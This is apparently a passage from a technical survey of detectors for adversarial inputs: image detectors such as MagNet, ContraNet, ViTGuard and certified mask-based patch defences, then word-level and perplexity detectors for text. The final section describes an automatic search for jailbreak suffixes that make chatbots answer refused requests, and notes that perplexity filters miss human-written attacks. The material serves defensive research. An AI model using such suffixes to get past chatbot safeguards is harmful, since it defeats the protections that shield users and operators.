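How well a filter detects attacks depends on what kind of detail it discards, as well as how much. On CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 smoothing disturbs clean images more than 4-bit colour does, but it detects nearly twice as many attacks. MagNet is designed to learn from the data which details to discard.

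### MagNet: a learned copy and two ways to compare it

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) replaced the fixed filter with an autoencoder, a neural network that encodes an image as internal features and rebuilds the image from them. They trained it only on clean images, assuming it would learn to reproduce normal images well and anything else badly.

MagNet's first test measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between an image and its rebuilt copy:

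E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

Meng and Chen used two versions, with p = 1 and p = 2. The first adds up the absolute differences, so small errors across many pixels can produce a large total, while the second gives more weight to large errors at a few pixels. The operator sets the threshold from the errors on clean images that the autoencoder was not trained on.

The second test runs the classifier on the image and on its copy, like feature squeezing, but compares the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two lists of probabilities and M is their average, this is

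JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is the divergence that Argos uses.

When the classifier is very confident, both predictions may be so close to 1 that the divergence is almost zero. MagNet therefore divides the classifier's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the leading one's raw score is ahead by 10 on the original and by 5 on the copy. Without this division, its probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.993, which are nearly the same. With T = 10, they become 0.73 and 0.62.

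The reconstruction error catches images that look unlike the training data, whatever the classifier predicts for them. It could flag a photograph of a tiger given to a digit classifier, even if the classifier labels both the photograph and its copy "8" with equal confidence. The divergence would miss that image. A slight attack may barely raise the reconstruction error, but if rebuilding the image removes the attack, the prediction changes and the divergence is large. Meng and Chen found the divergence more sensitive to powerful attacks. Neither test works on a slight attack that the autoencoder copies faithfully, because both the pixels and the prediction then stay much the same.

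That risk applies to MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder. None of its three small convolutional layers shrinks the image, so there is little to force it to discard fine detail. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with their own detector, feature squeezing, at the same false-positive rates. On MNIST digits, with 0.4% of clean images rejected, MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 79%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1.28% rejected, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 62%. Feature squeezing had caught 85% on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of about 5%, so the stricter rate lowered its detection considerably.

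MagNet also has a repair step. If the detectors don't flag an input, the classifier receives the rebuilt copy instead of the original, so attacks that make small changes and escape detection may still fail.

### ContraNet: rebuilding the whole image from its label

An autoencoder has no information about which class the classifier has predicted, so it has no reason to rebuild a mislabelled cat as anything but a cat. ContraNet supplies the label. A different Yang from the one behind ML-LOO led the work: Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*. It works in three steps:

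1. An encoder E summarises the image x as a short list of numbers, which describes features such as colour and texture.
2. A generator G draws a new image from this summary and the predicted label y, so that x′ = G(E(x), y).
3. A set of similarity tests compares x′ with x. If any one of them finds a mismatch, ContraNet rejects the image.

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The label adjusts the generator at every normalisation layer. Yang, Gao and colleagues added another discriminator that receives the difference between the original and the copy, for both right and wrong labels. This trains the generator to stay close to the original when the label is right.

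ContraNet faces the same difficulty as the filters. If the encoder's summary described the image completely, the generator could reproduce the attack without using the label. If the summary contained too little, the generator would produce a different cat even for a clean photograph labelled "cat". The similarity tests must therefore tolerate differences in detail but detect a change of class.

The first test is a neural network trained on pairs of images with matching and mismatched labels. The second is SSIM, a standard formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The third uses only the copy and rejects it if it is unrealistic, because a label that contradicts the summary tends to produce a poor copy. ContraNet's training does include some attacks, because Yang, Gao and colleagues used PGD examples when they trained the first test.

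The next table gives detection rates at two false-positive rates. The attacks had budgets of 8/255. EAD is a variant of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, 3% | Traffic signs, 5% | Traffic signs, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93% | 84% | 98% | 95% |
| BIM | 94% | 83% | 98% | 95% |
| EAD | 89% | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| C&W | 93% | 82% | 99% | 99% |

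On CIFAR-10, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 3% roughly doubles the number of missed attacks. The detection rates otherwise vary much less than those of PixelDefend or feature squeezing. The 93% for C&W is notable because the attack's margin was zero, which favours small changes. *MixDefense* (2021), which describes an earlier form of ContraNet, argues that a smaller change makes the contradiction clearer because the image still looks exactly like its true class. In line with this, the trained similarity network detected over 90% of PGD examples with budgets between 0.03 and 0.07, but did much worse above 0.1.

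ContraNet's lead over other detectors is harder to judge. In some rows of the published comparison, the detection rates for MagNet and feature squeezing rise as the false-positive rate falls, which cannot happen if the only change is a stricter threshold. For example, feature squeezing's detection rate for EAD on CIFAR-10 rises from 31% to 77%. The second figure is identical to MagNet's in the row above, so it is probably a copying error.

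Yang, Gao and colleagues also report the combined accuracy of the classifier and ContraNet on clean images. They count an image as correct if the classifier is right and ContraNet accepts it, or if the classifier is wrong and ContraNet rejects it. This accuracy was 92.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the classifier alone. Many of the false alarms they show are for degraded images that even people would find difficult. Some of the missed attacks had changed the image so much that it began to resemble the false class.

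ContraNet draws the entire image in one pass, whereas Argos, which also uses the predicted label, keeps most of the original pixels and generates the rest one at a time. ContraNet therefore checks an object in the top quarter as closely as the rest of the image, and its copy has no seam between old and new rows. It uses 4.65 billion operations per CIFAR-10 image, fewer than some classifiers need (a 152-layer ResNet uses 11.58 billion). But because every pixel is new, even a good copy differs from the original in many small ways, so ContraNet needs a trained network to compare the two.

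For larger photographs, Yang, Gao and colleagues trained a version of ContraNet at 256 × 256 pixels on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. It caught between 93% and 96% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. They also tried shrinking large images to 32 × 32 before checking them, which takes about 4% of the computation. This caught 87% or 88% of attacks on a set of ImageNet photographs with classes like those of CIFAR-10. Neither test includes classes that look alike, and the researchers acknowledge that ContraNet has trouble with them, as Argos does. For example, it may generate almost the same image for two dog breeds.

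### ViTGuard: hiding half the image

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. They divide an image into square patches and use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each patch draws on every other patch. An extra element called the CLS token gathers information from the patches, and the classifier makes its prediction from this token. In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) built a detector for these models and ruled out ML-LOO as impractical for 224 × 224 colour images.

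ViTGuard makes its copy with a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. It hides a random half of the patches, redraws them, and leaves the other half unchanged, so clean images change relatively little. The autoencoder cannot copy the hidden patches because it never sees them. However, the visible patches still carry the attacker's changes, and the autoencoder relies on those patches to redraw the rest.

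The detector then runs the classifier on both versions and measures two L2 distances at a chosen layer, one between the CLS token's attention weights over the patches and the other between the CLS tokens themselves. An operator can use one distance alone or raise an alarm when either is too large. The autoencoder trains only on clean images, but Sun and colleagues chose the layer by testing which worked best against FGSM.

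They compared ViTGuard with feature squeezing and with two other methods that rebuild the image. One uses a denoising autoencoder and scores the reconstruction error, as in MagNet's first test. The other uses Defense-GAN's generator and scores the change in the classifier's prediction, as in MagNet's second test. These are some of the AUCs for a transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The Patch-Fool attack changes only four of the 196 patches, but can change them by any amount.

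| Data set and attack | Autoencoder, pixel error | GAN, prediction change | Feature squeezing | ViTGuard, attention | ViTGuard, CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Patch-Fool | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, C&W | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
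| Tiny-ImageNet, Patch-Fool | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The autoencoder's pixel error is no better than guessing at detecting C&W. The attack's average L2 change on CIFAR-10 was 1.37, spread over 150,528 pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one 8-bit step per value, far too little to stand out from ordinary reconstruction errors. The GAN's copy reaches 0.99 on the same attack when the detector compares predictions. The model that rebuilds the image also differs, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap, but the result agrees with Meng and Chen's finding about MagNet.

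ViTGuard is the most consistent detector in the table, but only when it uses both of its distances. The GAN matches or narrowly beats it on C&W, at least by AUC.

Sun and colleagues also tried running the autoencoder twice with opposite masks, so that it redrew every patch of the image. In an early test on CIFAR-100, this raised the AUC by between 0.0001 and 0.007 for attacks spread across the whole image, which they judged too little to justify the extra computation. They used two runs for Patch-Fool, because a single random mask leaves two of the four altered patches in place on average. An operator who did not know which attack to expect would need two runs every time.

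A detector for transformers may not need to compare the input with a copy. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on differences between the attention patterns of normal and adversarial images, and reports AUCs above 0.95 for all six attacks tested.

### Rebuilding with diffusion models

Diffusion models make better images than MagNet's autoencoders, but Sun and colleagues left them out of their comparison because rebuilding one image can take hundreds of steps. The amount of noise added before rebuilding has the same role as the number of colours in feature squeezing. The model returns nearly the same image, with the attack still in it, if little noise is added, but has to generate detail that was not in the original if a lot is added.

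Much recent work on diffusion reconstruction aims to recognise AI-generated images, not adversarial ones. A widely used method called DIRE rebuilds an image with a diffusion model and measures how much the copy differs from the original. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this error is usually larger for real photographs than for generated images, because generated images already fit the model. Slight attacks are therefore harder to detect from the same error, since clean photographs already have substantial errors.

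The paper also shows that a low reconstruction error is an unreliable sign of a generated image. The researchers used a diffusion model to alter what a reinforcement-learning agent sees, and trained a DIRE classifier to detect generated images. The classifier flagged ordinary diffusion outputs but missed the attack. They conjecture that steering the model towards harmful images also raised the reconstruction error, which made the results look like real images.

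Comparing predictions may be a better use of a diffusion copy than measuring pixel errors. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reports that rebuilding an image with diffusion can weaken adversarial changes. If so, the classifier's prediction should differ between an adversarial image and its copy, as MagNet's second test requires. But *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its diffusion copy, and that attacks exploiting this reduced the accuracy of detectors of AI-generated images to near chance.

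## Sliding masks against adversarial patches: detection with a guarantee

ViTGuard hides half of an image at random, so some of the attacker's changes usually stay visible. If the attacker can alter only one small region, a detector can instead slide a mask across the image until it has covered every place that region could be, so at least one masked copy contains none of the attacker's changes. For some images, this is enough to prove that the detector will catch every successful attack of this kind, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

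### The patch attack

In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only inside one small region. A sticker on a road sign is the usual example. The patch may be easy to see, but drivers are used to stickers on signs and read the signs anyway.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, measured how large a patch needs to be. They took 100 MNIST digits, chose a very unlikely false label for each, and searched every position for a patch that would produce it. They succeeded on 19% of the digits with 4 × 4 patches, 45% with 6 × 6 patches and 80% with 8 × 8 patches. A 6 × 6 patch covers less than 5% of the image. On the digits where this size worked, it worked in 41 different positions on average, so a defender is unlikely to guess where the patch will be.

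### Minority Reports

To defend against patches of up to 5 × 5 pixels, McCoyd and colleagues cover part of the image with a 7 × 7 grey square and run the classifier on the result. They move the square by one pixel and repeat. The square has 22 × 22 possible positions on a 28 × 28 digit, so the classifier makes 484 predictions. ML-LOO also masks an image many times, but it hides only a single pixel value each time, so it cannot hide a whole patch.

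The grey square is two pixels wider than the largest patch, so it hides the whole patch at nine positions, which form a 3 × 3 block. The attacker cannot influence the predictions made at those positions, which are the "minority" in the detector's name. They should all give the true class even if every other prediction is wrong.

The detector checks every 3 × 3 block of predictions. In the simplest version, a block votes for a class only if all nine predictions agree on it, and the detector raises an alarm if blocks vote for different classes. In the full version, a block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold τ. A single stray error on a clean image therefore doesn't cause a false alarm, though a cluster of errors can.

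The guarantee applies to a clean image only if every block votes for the correct class. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one of those votes stays correct, so any vote for another class creates a conflict. If even one block abstains, the guarantee fails, because a patch hidden by that block might change all the other votes without creating a conflict.

McCoyd and colleagues report results at several settings of τ. Clean accuracy in this table is the share of clean images that the system labels correctly without an alarm. Certified accuracy is the share for which the guarantee also holds.

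| Data set | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High τ | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium τ | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low τ | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| MNIST | High τ | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| MNIST | Medium τ | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | Low τ | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Without the detector, the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 92.5% of clean images. At the high setting, the detector barely lowers that accuracy, but its guarantee covers fewer than half of the images. At the low setting, the guarantee covers 78%, but clean accuracy falls by about 14 points.

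McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifier on images with random squares missing, and found the defence "extremely ineffective" without that training. The training barely changed accuracy on whole images, but an operator who does not want to retrain an existing classifier may not get a useful guarantee.

### The argument step by step

Many later detectors use a simpler rule, without blocks or votes, that flags an image if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this one-masking agreement. Let x be a clean image with true label y, x′ the same image with a patch added, and f the classifier. The argument assumes that some mask in the set covers the patch and that f labels every masked copy of x correctly.

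1. Let M be the mask that covers the patch. The two images differ only under M, so their masked copies are identical.
2. The classifier labels the masked copy of x as y. It must therefore label the masked copy of x′ as y too.
3. Suppose the attack succeeds, so that f(x′) is some label other than y.
4. The unmasked x′ and its copy under M now have different labels, and the detector raises an alarm.

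The attacker can only leave the label correct or set off the alarm. None of the steps depends on what the patch looks like, how the attacker found it, or what the attacker knows. The result therefore covers every patch that meets the conditions, whereas a detection rate for ML-LOO or Argos describes only the attacks tested.

### How many masks it takes

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a general recipe for a set of masks that covers every possible patch. Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the largest patch is p pixels wide, and each mask starts s pixels after the one before. Then

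mask width m = p + s − 1

positions per axis = (n − m) / s, rounded up, plus 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 32, the masks are 32 + 32 − 1 = 63 pixels wide. Crossing the image takes (224 − 63) / 32 = 5.03 steps, which rounds up to 6. Including the starting position, there are 7 positions along each axis, and so 49 masks.

The masks are just wide enough that at least one always covers the whole patch. Counting from 0, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 62 and the second covers pixels 32 to 94. A 32-pixel patch that extends one pixel past the first mask starts at pixel 32, so the second mask covers it completely.

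A longer stride means fewer runs of the classifier but larger masks, as these figures for the same image and patch show:

| Stride | Mask width | Masks in total | Share of the image that each mask hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37,249 | 2% |
| 16 | 47 | 169 | 4% |
| 32 | 63 | 49 | 8% |
| 33 | 64 | 36 | 8% |
| 64 | 95 | 16 | 18% |

Increasing the stride from 32 to 33 reduces the number of masks from 49 to 36 by removing the seventh position on each axis, which covers only patches at the very edge. Zhou and colleagues also use 36 masks and report 0.16 seconds per image.

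The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only the pixels inside one square patch no wider than p. The patch can be anywhere and contain anything. With the 63-pixel masks above, no mask fully covers even a 33-pixel patch if it lies on pixels 31 to 63, because the first mask misses its last column and the second misses its first. The guarantee also doesn't cover a PGD attack that shifts every pixel slightly.

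The defender can prepare for other patch shapes or for several patches, but has to choose the shape and number in advance. For two patches, the detector applies two masks at once, so 36 masks give 666 combinations if a mask can pair with itself. When Zhou and colleagues tested their detector, HiCert, on two patches and on rectangular ones, certified accuracy changed by no more than 2% and false alarms rose modestly.

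### What agreement costs on clean images

Under the agreement rule, a clean image raises a false alarm if any one mask changes its label. Suppose that each of 49 masks does so 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The share of clean images that the detector flags is then

1 − 0.995⁴⁹ = 22%

In practice, failures under different masks are not independent. A photograph with a small or partly hidden object may change label under several neighbouring masks, while a clear one keeps its label under all of them. The share of images the detector flags therefore depends on how much the failures overlap. If each mask changes the label of 0.5% of images, the share ranges from 0.5%, when the same images fail under every mask, to 24.5%, when no image fails under more than one.

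A mask's effect on a classifier can depend heavily on its position. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) slid 9 × 9 masks over 32 × 32 images of traffic signs from the German benchmark. A normally trained network misread about 3% of signs when the mask was at the border and 50% to 59% when it was over the centre, where the digits or symbol are. The network misread only 2% of unmasked signs, so an agreement test on it would flag well over half of all clean signs.

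The false-alarm rate also follows from published certified accuracies. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly, the agreement rule either certifies it or flags it, because a wrong label on any masked copy differs from the original's label. The share of correctly classified images that the rule flags is therefore 1 − (certified accuracy / ordinary accuracy). The next table applies this formula to Zhou and colleagues' results for 16-pixel patches. MAE is a classifier built on a masked autoencoder, the type of model that ViTGuard uses to fill in hidden patches.

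| Classifier | Signs: accuracy | Signs: certified | Signs: flagged | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: certified | ImageNet: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 97.5% | 82.2% | 16% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 13% |
| Vision transformer | 98.8% | 59.1% | 40% | 81.7% | 68.9% | 16% |
| ResNet | 97.9% | 42.8% | 56% | 80.4% | 61.1% | 24% |

All three classifiers are about equally accurate on unmasked signs, but the ResNet causes more than three times as many false alarms as MAE. A likely reason is that MAE was pretrained on images with missing parts. An operator choosing a classifier for this kind of detector should therefore test it on masked images, since accuracy on unmasked images is a poor guide to the number of false alarms.

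With 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, the MAE version certifies 69.3% of images and flags 16.0% of those it classifies correctly. It also flags many that it misclassifies, for a total of 24.1% of all clean images. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the best published result for the agreement rule is from the ViP detector, with 83.7% accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy. By the same calculation, ViP flags about 11% of the images it classifies correctly.

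### PatchGuard++ and HiCert: two ways to treat doubtful images

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduced false alarms and computing time. Its detector ignores a disagreement unless the classifier's confidence in the masked prediction is above a threshold τ. The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to label every masked copy of the clean image correctly, with confidence above τ. Otherwise the detector might ignore the one prediction that the attacker cannot affect.

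PatchGuard++ saves time by masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. In most networks, a patch can affect nearly all the features in the later layers, so Xiang and Mittal used BagNet-33, in which each feature depends on only a 33 × 33 region of the image. If neighbouring regions are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect a block at most 8 features wide, and a mask of that size placed over the block removes the patch's influence. The network extracts the features once and repeats only the final step for each mask. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation as their method for similar certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

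The small regions make the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard++ had a clean accuracy of 62.9% and a certified accuracy of 28.0% at τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.3, clean accuracy was 56.1% and certified accuracy was 45.4%.

HiCert uses confidence in the opposite way. It flags an image if any masked copy has a different label or a confidence below τ, so it can certify some images that the agreement rule cannot. Suppose a clean "50" sign gets the label "100" under one mask, with a confidence of 0.6. An attacker can put a patch in the area that mask covers and design it so that the unmasked image and all the other masked copies also get the label "100". The labels now match, so the agreement rule does not flag the image. But because the mask hides the whole patch, that copy's confidence is still 0.6, and HiCert flags the image if τ is 0.8.

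Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules with the same MAE classifier on ImageNet, using 32-pixel patches:

| Rule | Certified | Certified and not flagged when clean | Correctly classified clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| Agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
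| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is only half a percentage point below the classifier's accuracy, but the detector also flags nearly half of the clean images that the classifier gets right. HiCert counts an image as certified even if the detector flags the clean version, so a detector that flagged every input would certify every image. The plain agreement rule gives the highest share of images that are both certified and usable.

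At the same τ, PatchGuard++ and HiCert have the same share of certified, unflagged images. The main difference is that PatchGuard++ accepts most doubtful images without a guarantee, while HiCert flags them. HiCert's approach suits a checkpoint where a person can inspect each flagged item, but it is poorly suited to a car that would hand control back to the driver at every second sign.

Accepting doubtful images is risky. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many images they could not certify were secure. But a real attack that Zhou and colleagues ran against the agreement rule, using 32-pixel patches, succeeded on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images. The classifier already got more than half of those wrong, which makes them easier to attack. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the uncertified images, so McCoyd and colleagues' suspicion has more support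 there.

### From an alarm to a correct label

An attacker who cannot get a wrong label past the detector can still set off the alarm every time, and a driverless car may have nobody to take over when that happens. PatchCleanser therefore tries to recover the correct label. If the masked copies disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority in turn and adds a second mask in every position. If the label stays the same wherever the second mask is placed, the first mask has probably removed the patch, and PatchCleanser returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

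The guarantee requires the classifier to be right under every pair of masks, which is harder than being right under each mask alone. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of traffic sign images using a normally trained ResNet-50. Training the same network on signs with pairs of masks applied raised the share to 60.0%, although they trained each network only once and tested on 2,000 images.

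These certified accuracies are measured on test images whose true labels are known, but an operator receives an unlabelled image that may already contain a patch. If the agreement rule raises no alarm, the image could be clean or a patched version of an image that the rule never certified. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that mask-based detectors give no guarantee for an individual input after deployment.

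MRCert is a recovery method that can provide a certificate by applying up to four masks at once. It assumes that the input is either clean or has a single patch of limited size. With 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and it could guarantee the correct label against any such patch for 39.5% of clean test images. It could also guarantee a certificate for every patched version an operator might receive, but only for 15.6% of the images.

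## Leaving out words and measuring perplexity in text

Leaving out one part at a time takes far less computation with text than with images, because a text such as a film review has only a few hundred words. An attacker cannot change a word by an invisibly small amount, as they can a pixel value, so many attacks on text classifiers swap a few words for near-synonyms until the predicted label changes, while trying to preserve the grammar and meaning.

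### Leaving out one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, applied the leave-one-out idea to these attacks. They replace one word at a time with a token that stands for an unknown word, and measure how firmly the original prediction holds. If y* is the class that the classifier predicts for the full text, the score for word i is

WDR(i) = (logit of y* without word i) − (highest logit of any other class without word i)

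Word-level differential reaction (WDR) is computed from logits, the classifier's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. A word's WDR is positive if the predicted class stays the same when the word is removed and negative if it changes. Using logits avoids a weakness of ML-LOO's simple form, in which the measured effect of removing any word shrinks as the classifier's confidence approaches 1.

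Suppose a classifier correctly labels "Dull plot and awful acting" as a negative review. An attacker changes "awful" to "frightful", and the label becomes positive.

| Word left out | WDR, clean sentence | WDR, adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| plot | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| and | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| awful / frightful | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| acting | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Without "awful" or "frightful", the two sentences are identical, so the classifier gives them the same logits, with "negative" ahead by 1.5. That matches the clean sentence's label but not the adversarial sentence's. The guarantee for sliding masks rests on the same reasoning. The reasoning is less certain here because attackers often replace several words, and leaving out one keeps the others in place. Leaving out one may still be enough to restore the correct label. In a film review from the paper, the attack had changed "worst"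 to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and leaving out either new word restored it.

The detector sorts the scores into 1.5, 2.5, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0 for the clean sentence and −1.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.8 for the adversarial one. It pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The first three scores had the most influence on the result, which makes sense because most attacks need only two or three replacements. ML-LOO's interquartile range would be a poor choice here because it ignores a few extreme values.

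### Results and false alarms on reviews

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 clean and 1,500 adversarial IMDb film reviews. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the attack was PWWS, which replaces influential words with synonyms. They then tested the detector on other attacks and data sets without retraining it. They compared it with FGWS, an earlier detector that relies on word frequency.

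The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

These are some of the results with DistilBERT as the classifier. AG News contains news articles in four categories, and Rotten Tomatoes contains short film reviews. TextFooler also replaces important words, while BAE uses a language model to find replacements that fit the context.

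| Data set and attack | WDR: F1 | WDR: detected | FGWS: F1 | FGWS: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2% | 89.5 | 82.7% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 86.0 | 77.6% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0 | 96.3% | 65.6 | 50.2% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1% | 89.5 | 84.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1% | 78.9 | 67.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 29.4 | 18.5% |

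The detector transfers to new attacks better than ML-LOO did, at least among attacks that replace words. It had the higher F1 score in 22 of the 28 tests in the paper, but it also raises many false alarms. These are its results on IMDb and PWWS at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 95.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 14.1% |
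| 0.15 | 98.4% | 17.7% |

Mosca and colleagues describe the loss of precision from a lower threshold as small, from 92.5% to 91.5%. Those figures appear to be averages over the two labels, "original" and "adversarial". With equal numbers of clean and adversarial reviews, the share of flagged reviews that are actually adversarial falls from 90% to 85%.

On Rotten Tomatoes, the F1 score and detection rate against PWWS attacks imply that WDR flagged 36% to 45% of clean reviews, depending on how the paper calculates F1. The same calculation gives 4% to 10% for FGWS. On IMDb, it gives about 10% for WDR and 2% to 4% for FGWS. WDR's higher detection rate therefore comes partly from flagging more clean reviews, and comparing the detectors at a fixed false-positive rate could give quite different results.

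Mosca and colleagues attribute the weak results on Rotten Tomatoes to the length of the reviews. The classification of a short review may depend on a single word, such as "awful" in "I thought this was awful". If the classifier predicts a positive review when "awful" is removed, the score is negative, as it would be after an attack.

The method runs the classifier once per word and once on the full text. A 300-word review takes 301 runs, about a tenth as many as ML-LOO needs for a CIFAR-10 image.

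### Perplexity

A detector can also check how probable a text is, as PixelDefend does for images. Language models suit this well because they already give a probability for each token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. PixelDefend's bits per dimension measure the same thing on a logarithmic scale, so 3 bits per dimension correspond to a perplexity of 2³, or 8.

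Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.004, or about 4. If a token with a probability of 0.0001 replaces the last one, the perplexity rises to about 32.

### Filters for language-model prompts

Interest in perplexity filters grew in 2023, after Zou and colleagues published an automatic search for strings that make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. The search adds a string to the end of a request and keeps changing the string's tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. It doesn't reward grammar or meaning, so the result is usually a jumble of words, word fragments and punctuation to which a language model assigns very low probability.

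Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with this search and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older, fairly small language model. Except for prompts that still contained the search's placeholder text, all scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the examples scored above 1,000.

They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Most of the prompts in proper English had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores occurred especially with single words and short phrases, and with text that contained:

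- programming code or mathematical expressions
- words from languages other than English
- misspellings
- unusual symbols

Short prompts score high partly because the model has little context for predicting them, and partly because there are few other tokens to balance an unusual one. If a misspelling has a probability of 0.0001 and every other token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 316 for a two-token prompt and 14 for a twenty-token prompt. Prompts in other languages can score high because the scoring model, GPT-2, was trained mainly on English web pages and can assign a low probability to an ordinary question in a language that was rare in its training data. A filter based on GPT-2 would produce more false alarms for people who do not write in English.

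Alon and Kamfonas do not give a false-positive rate for a simple threshold, but their F2 scores put an upper limit on it. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to the detection rate. The F2 score for machine-generated attacks at a threshold of 400 implies that the filter flagged at most about 1% of ordinary prompts. But attacks made up less than 1% of the data, so if the filter caught all of them, roughly two in five alarms were false. A threshold of 1,000 would avoid many of these false alarms but miss about one attack in ten.

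To solve this, they trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. Each attack is fairly long because it consists of a full request and an added string, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity are very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, and its F2 score implies almost no false alarms. But it missed all 23 attack prompts written by people, which had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

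### How many ordinary prompts the filters flag

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured false alarms for two filters on five chat models, using each model to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. The first filter uses the perplexity of the whole prompt. The second divides the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window's perplexity is too high, because an average over the whole prompt can hide a short strange passage.

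Both filters caught nearly all the strings from the automatic search. The next table shows the share of ordinary instructions they flagged. These instructions came from AlpacaEval, a set researchers use to test how well chatbots follow instructions.

| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
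| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

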